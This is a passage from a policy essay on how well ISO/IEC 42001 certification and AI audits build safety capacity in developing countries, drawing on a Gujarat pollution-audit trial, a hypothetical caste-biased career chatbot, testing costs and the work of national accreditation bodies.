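| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid the auditor | The plant | A central fund |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat measurements | None that auditors knew about | 20% of readings |
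| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year |

Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated the auditor's measurements unannounced, typically ten days later, testing for the same pollutants at the same places. Near the end of the trial, they also repeated measurements at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors beforehand. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors under the new system earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

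Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as meeting the legal limit, and many of these false readings were just below it. Under the new system, the share was 23 percentage points lower, or about 6 percent. Some audit firms, including 15 of the 34 active in 2010, worked under both systems at once. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's work under the two systems, the improvement remained, so it didn't come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

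Pollution also fell modestly, by 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution most, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. Accurate reports might have had much less effect without a regulator that acted on them.

The trial tested all four changes as a package, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the change in who paid. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, an auditor who earns a higher fee but still depends on the plant for next year's work has good reason to stay lenient. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

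Gujarat's regulator later made several of the changes permanent. Its January 2015 scheme provided for random assignment, fixed fees and repeat checks, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a 2019 summary by 3ie, which supported the trial.

AI certification has some safeguards against the same problem. Accreditation bodies supervise certification bodies, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets starting figures for audit time, which makes it harder to sell an audit for less than it costs to do properly. But Gujarat also had qualified auditors and official supervision, and these didn't prevent false reports.

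An accreditation body could copy the repeat checks fairly cheaply. Suppose a country has 100 firms with ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and a second auditor spends two days at 20 of them each year. At the $250 a day assumed earlier for a Kenyan auditor, the checks would cost $10,000 a year, or $100 per certified firm. Random assignment of auditors would be harder to copy because a firm that disliked its auditor could go to a certification body abroad.

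Repeat checks of AI audits would also be less conclusive than repeat measurements of a chimney's emissions, which should produce similar numbers. Two honest auditors can disagree about whether a risk assessment is good enough. The closest equivalent to a pollution reading is a test result. If the Nairobi company's records list 92 percent accuracy on Swahili complaints, a second tester can rerun the test to check that figure.

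### What an AI audit leaves to others

Dias's study *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, published by the non-profit Partnership on AI in February 2026, distinguishes procedural evaluations from substantive ones. A procedural evaluation checks whether an organisation has followed certain steps, and Dias classes ISO/IEC 42001 as procedural. A substantive evaluation examines the AI itself, how people interact with it, or its effects on society. The table compares an ISO/IEC 42001 audit with four kinds of safety work.

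| Safety work | What the auditor can check | What someone else still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the AI | Whether the company ran the tests it planned | Design good tests, run them and judge the answers |
| Testing in local languages | Whether the company considered the people who use those languages | Write test questions with native speakers and find people to mark the answers |
| Reporting incidents | Whether the company records and corrects failures | Collect reports from many companies and look for patterns |
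| Regulation | Whether the company has identified the laws that apply to it | Investigate, order changes and penalise companies that refuse |

A 2025 test shows why local languages need separate work. Safety institutes and other agencies from Kenya, Singapore, the UK and elsewhere tested models in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu. They looked at privacy, crime, intellectual property and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. Dias reports that the safeguards worked less well in languages other than English, and that automatic translation of datasets wasn't good enough. The Nairobi company could pass every audit without learning that a model it rents has weaker safeguards in other languages.

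Incident reports are most useful when someone compares them. Suppose 30 companies rent the same model and each gets two complaints about the same kind of insulting answer. Each company might treat its two complaints as bad luck, record them and satisfy its auditor, but an authority that received all 60 would suspect the model.

Even so, a procedural audit may be a sensible place for a poor country to start. Dias calls assurance of organisations "low-hanging fruit" and suggests giving it priority alongside critical uses such as health care when resources are scarce. A regulator can deal more easily with a company that has put someone in charge of AI and keeps a log of failures. But Dias also recommends doing both kinds of evaluation together as far as possible, and a country that audited only procedures would miss many problems in the AI itself.

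### Caste bias in an Indian chatbot

Suppose a 20-person company in Jaipur uses a foreign company's model to run a chatbot that gives career advice in Hindi and English. Users type their names when they start, and the chatbot recommends lower-paid jobs to people whose surnames are common among Dalits, the castes that others once treated as untouchable.

A standard bias test might miss this. According to Dias, the well-known benchmark BBQ covers nine kinds of bias, including race, religion and gender, but not caste. Indian evaluators have had to adapt it heavily or build new tests. In one project, they checked the existing questions by hand, changed or added some, and had people confirm that the revised set suited India. They then had to machine-translate the questions into seven Indian languages, have human translators check the translations, and work out new ways to score the answers before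 they could start testing models.

The Jaipur company could check its own product with a smaller test. Its staff might write 400 pairs of questions, identical except that one has a Dalit surname and the other an upper-caste surname. Suppose the chatbot recommends a low-paid job in response to 15 percent of the questions with Dalit surnames and 5 percent of the others. Chance is very unlikely to explain that gap across 400 pairs. With only 20 pairs, the same percentages would mean three such recommendations against one, which could easily be chance.

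Whether an ISO/IEC 42001 audit helps to uncover the bias depends mostly on what the company has already done.

| What the company did | Likely result of the audit | What happens to the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Never considered caste | Depends on whether the auditor thinks of it | Probably nobody finds it |
| Planned a caste test but didn't run it | The auditor records a failure if the sample includes it | The company may find it later |
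| Ran BBQ and got a good score | Probably a pass | Nobody finds it |
| Found the gap and judged it acceptable | Possibly a pass | The company knows, but users still get biased advice |
| Found the gap and fixed it | Probably a pass | It shrinks or disappears |

The audit is most useful in the second case because it holds the company to its own plan. In the first case, the auditor's background matters a lot. An Indian auditor would probably notice that an impact assessment for a career chatbot leaves out caste, and could record a nonconformity. A European auditor working remotely might see a long section on race and gender and move on. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the audit team to know about bias, but it can't list every kind of bias in every country.

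The company in the third row worries me more than the one that never considered caste, because its good BBQ score would reassure the auditor and the customers.

Annual audits can also find bias late. If the foreign company updates its model in March and the bias appears then, an auditor who visited in February won't return for about a year. A monthly test would find the bias within weeks, if the company chose to run one.

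### What assurance practitioners report

For the Partnership on AI study, Dias drew on interviews with 20 people who do AI assurance in East and Southeast Asia, Latin America and Africa. They came from civil society groups, assurance firms and universities. They would benefit from more demand and funding for their work, and 20 interviews can't represent three regions. The study is still valuable because they see problems that certificate counts don't show.

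One interviewee said that certification bodies in many developing countries lack the money and staff to add AI to their services. ISO/IEC 42001 is also new, and many of its potential users don't yet understand it well. If this is typical, it supports the worry that foreign buyers will ask for certificates too early.

Another interviewee said that the companies doing AI assurance in developing countries are mainly those with international clients, and that rules such as the EU's AI Act drive their interest. This supports the local-demand argument, because it suggests that foreign demand pays for most of the assurance work. But foreign clients pay only for assurance of what they buy. The Jaipur company's chatbot has only Indian users, so a Dutch retailer would have no reason to ask about it. Even if the company also exported an invoicing tool, it could limit its management system to that tool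 and leave the chatbot out.

Dias also warns that demanding professional standards could drive local assurers out of business, because many have unconventional careers and struggle to get internationally recognised credentials. Such standards might exclude the kind of expertise that Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian civil society organisation, has used. It brought together native Hindi speakers, including social workers, journalists and members of affected communities, to write more than 1,000 test prompts about hate speech and sex-related crimes. A social worker from that group might notice sooner than a foreign software engineer that tests about caste were missing. But ISO/IEC 42006 requires auditors to have four years of work in information technology or data protection, so the social worker could probably only advise an audit team.

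Lower requirements would also let in some bad auditors. The Gujarat trial suggests that checking auditors' work more and relying on their credentials less could reduce that risk. Some of Dias's interviewees wanted international assurance standards to prioritize professional expertise and openness about the process over particular methods or thresholds. Openness would make repeat checks easier, but without any thresholds, a checker could confirm a test result and still not know whether it was good enough.

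Limited public funding is another constraint. Dias puts the initial allocations for trust and safety at about $2 million in India and $7 million in Brazil. In 2025, the AI safety institutes received $82 million in the United States, $65 million in the UK, $51 million in the EU and $36.5 million in Canada. The comparison is rough because these budgets may not cover the same work. Even if staff in India cost a sixth as much as in the UK, $2 million would pay for only as much staff time as $12 million would in the UK, which is less than a fifth of the British budget.

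### What testing costs

The best-known cost figure in the study is out of date. It comes from Stanford University's 2022 HELM project, which tested 30 models in 42 scenarios. The project spent $38,001 on access to closed models and used about 19,500 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time for open ones. Running a model has become much cheaper since then, and a company with one chatbot doesn't need to test 30 models.

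The caste test for the Jaipur chatbot would consist of 800 questions. If each question and answer together use 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and the model costs $10 per million tokens, the computing would cost $8. If staff spend five minutes writing and checking each question and three minutes judging each answer, the work would take about 13 days. At the $70 a day used earlier for Kenyan staff, that comes to about $930. Repeating the work in seven languages would cost about $6,500 in staff time and $56 in computing.

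These prices are assumptions, but staff cost so much more than computing that the computing price could rise tenfold without changing the conclusion. For a small test of a rented model, the scarce resource is people who know the language and the society. Another model could judge the answers, though Dias thinks people should still check its work. Free software, such as Inspect from the UK's AI Security Institute and Moonshot from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, can automate much of the rest.

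Many of Dias's interviewees nevertheless named a lack of computing power as a major obstacle. Their argument is stronger when testers run open models themselves. Dias reports that GPUs on Google's cloud service cost $500 to $64,000 a month. If testers could rent by the hour, the top price would be about $88 an hour, or $880 for a ten-hour test. A bank could easily afford that, but a volunteer group that wanted to test 20 models might not be able to.

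Privacy law can make testing expensive even where computing is cheap. AICE Africa, the Kenyan organisation helping to set up Eswatini's AI safety centre, has used federated learning, which keeps data on local devices, and blockchain cryptography to assess AI safety within data protection laws. Dias reports that both methods are difficult and costly, and that anonymising the data could have protected privacy about as well for much less money. A government that wants more local testing could therefore start by clarifying what its privacy law allows testers to do.

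### New auditors, accreditors and safety institutes

India has moved further than most developing countries on certification. In April 2026 its accreditation body, NABCB, approved Bureau Veritas (India) to certify AI management systems, according to NABCB's *News Updates* (2026). An Indian company can therefore get an accredited certificate without going abroad, although Bureau Veritas is a French group and some of the profit may leave the country. NABCB also requires certification bodies in the scheme to move to ISO/IEC 42006 by 31 July 2027.

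India also has many organisations that could follow. NABCB has accredited 81 certification bodies, 74 of them in India, for management systems of all kinds. Most probably have no AI auditors yet, but they already know how to plan an audit, sample records and handle complaints. A country with only two or three certification bodies has much less to build on.

Foreign rules can prompt training quickly. On 9 and 10 April 2026, NABCB trained assessors on the EU's carbon border levy, covering both the law and how to calculate emissions. A senior official from India's commerce department told them that Indian industry needed to be ready. This is good evidence for part of the local-demand argument, since a European rule led an Indian institution to teach a partly technical skill locally. But trainers have less reason to teach AI testing, because ISO/IEC 42001 prescribes no test of an AI system, whereas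 EU law sets out how to calculate emissions.

African countries are starting from a smaller base. SanCert has audited Snode Technologies in South Africa, and Eswatini's centre plans to train auditors. Later in April, NABCB met the Kenya Accreditation Service in Prague to share good practice and discuss further cooperation. NABCB doesn't mention AI in its account of the meeting, but India's checklist for AI certification bodies is public, so Kenya could adapt it instead of writing its own.

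Safety institutes are more directly involved in testing than accreditation bodies. When Dias wrote, Kenya was the only developing country in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, although India and China also had a dedicated institute or agency. Kenya's membership matters because the country took part in the ten-language test, where its participants could learn how other countries design and score tests. But one joint exercise won't create a permanent testing team, which would need funding between exercises.

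Governments also need officials who can question what companies tell them. AI Safety Asia, a non-profit, trained directorate-level Indonesian officials for two days and the senior managers who carry out AI policy for four. A good four-day course could teach an official to ask why a chatbot's impact assessment leaves out a group of users, but not how to build a test of the chatbot's effects on that group.

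### Whether compliance skills lead to testing skills

Unlike an auditor, a tester needs to design questions, run them through an AI system, judge the answers and work out whether differences in the results are real or due to chance. Some skills overlap, such as knowing how AI systems usually fail, but most people would need substantial training to move from one job to the other.

Compliance work can still create demand for testing. An auditor may reject a risk assessment that contains no evidence, and the company may then hire a tester. If each certified firm bought three days of outside testing a year, and a tester worked 150 days a year for such clients, 50 certified firms would keep one tester employed. The same firms would employ about two auditors, by the earlier estimate of 23 firms per auditor. Demand for certificates could support a few testers in Kenya, but only if auditors regularly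 insisted on test results.

Certification seems unlikely to change practice or build safety capacity. A certification body that insists on expensive tests may lose clients to one that accepts a short document. Pollution auditing in Gujarat had much the same problem, because industrial plants chose and paid their own auditors. A company that wants only the certificate will buy the cheapest evidence that satisfies its auditor.

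The local-language testing that Dias describes mostly came from outside certification. Some came from Tattle, a civil society organisation. Government agencies ran the ten-language test, and a national research programme in Singapore built a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages. None of these projects began with a company that wanted an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but Dias chose them to illustrate policy advice, so they aren't a fair sample of all testing.

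Testing may influence certification more than certification influences testing. Once Indian researchers publish a good caste-bias test, an auditor can ask the Jaipur company why it didn't use the test, and the company can no longer answer that no suitable one exists. The audit becomes more demanding without any change to the standard. For a country with little money, paying local speakers to build a few public tests may therefore improve certification more than training extra auditors would improve testing.

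In 2025, Singapore's government and the AI Verify Foundation paired 17 organisations that used AI with 16 testing specialists, some from other Southeast Asian countries. They tested whole systems in the settings where they were used, and found that an error rate acceptable for a customer service chatbot might be unacceptable in a clinic. Kenya could run a smaller version in which trainee auditors watched local testers examine a product before auditing the company that made it. The auditors would then be less likely to accept a policy document and a good score on the wrong test as sufficient evidence, though they wouldn't become testers themselves.
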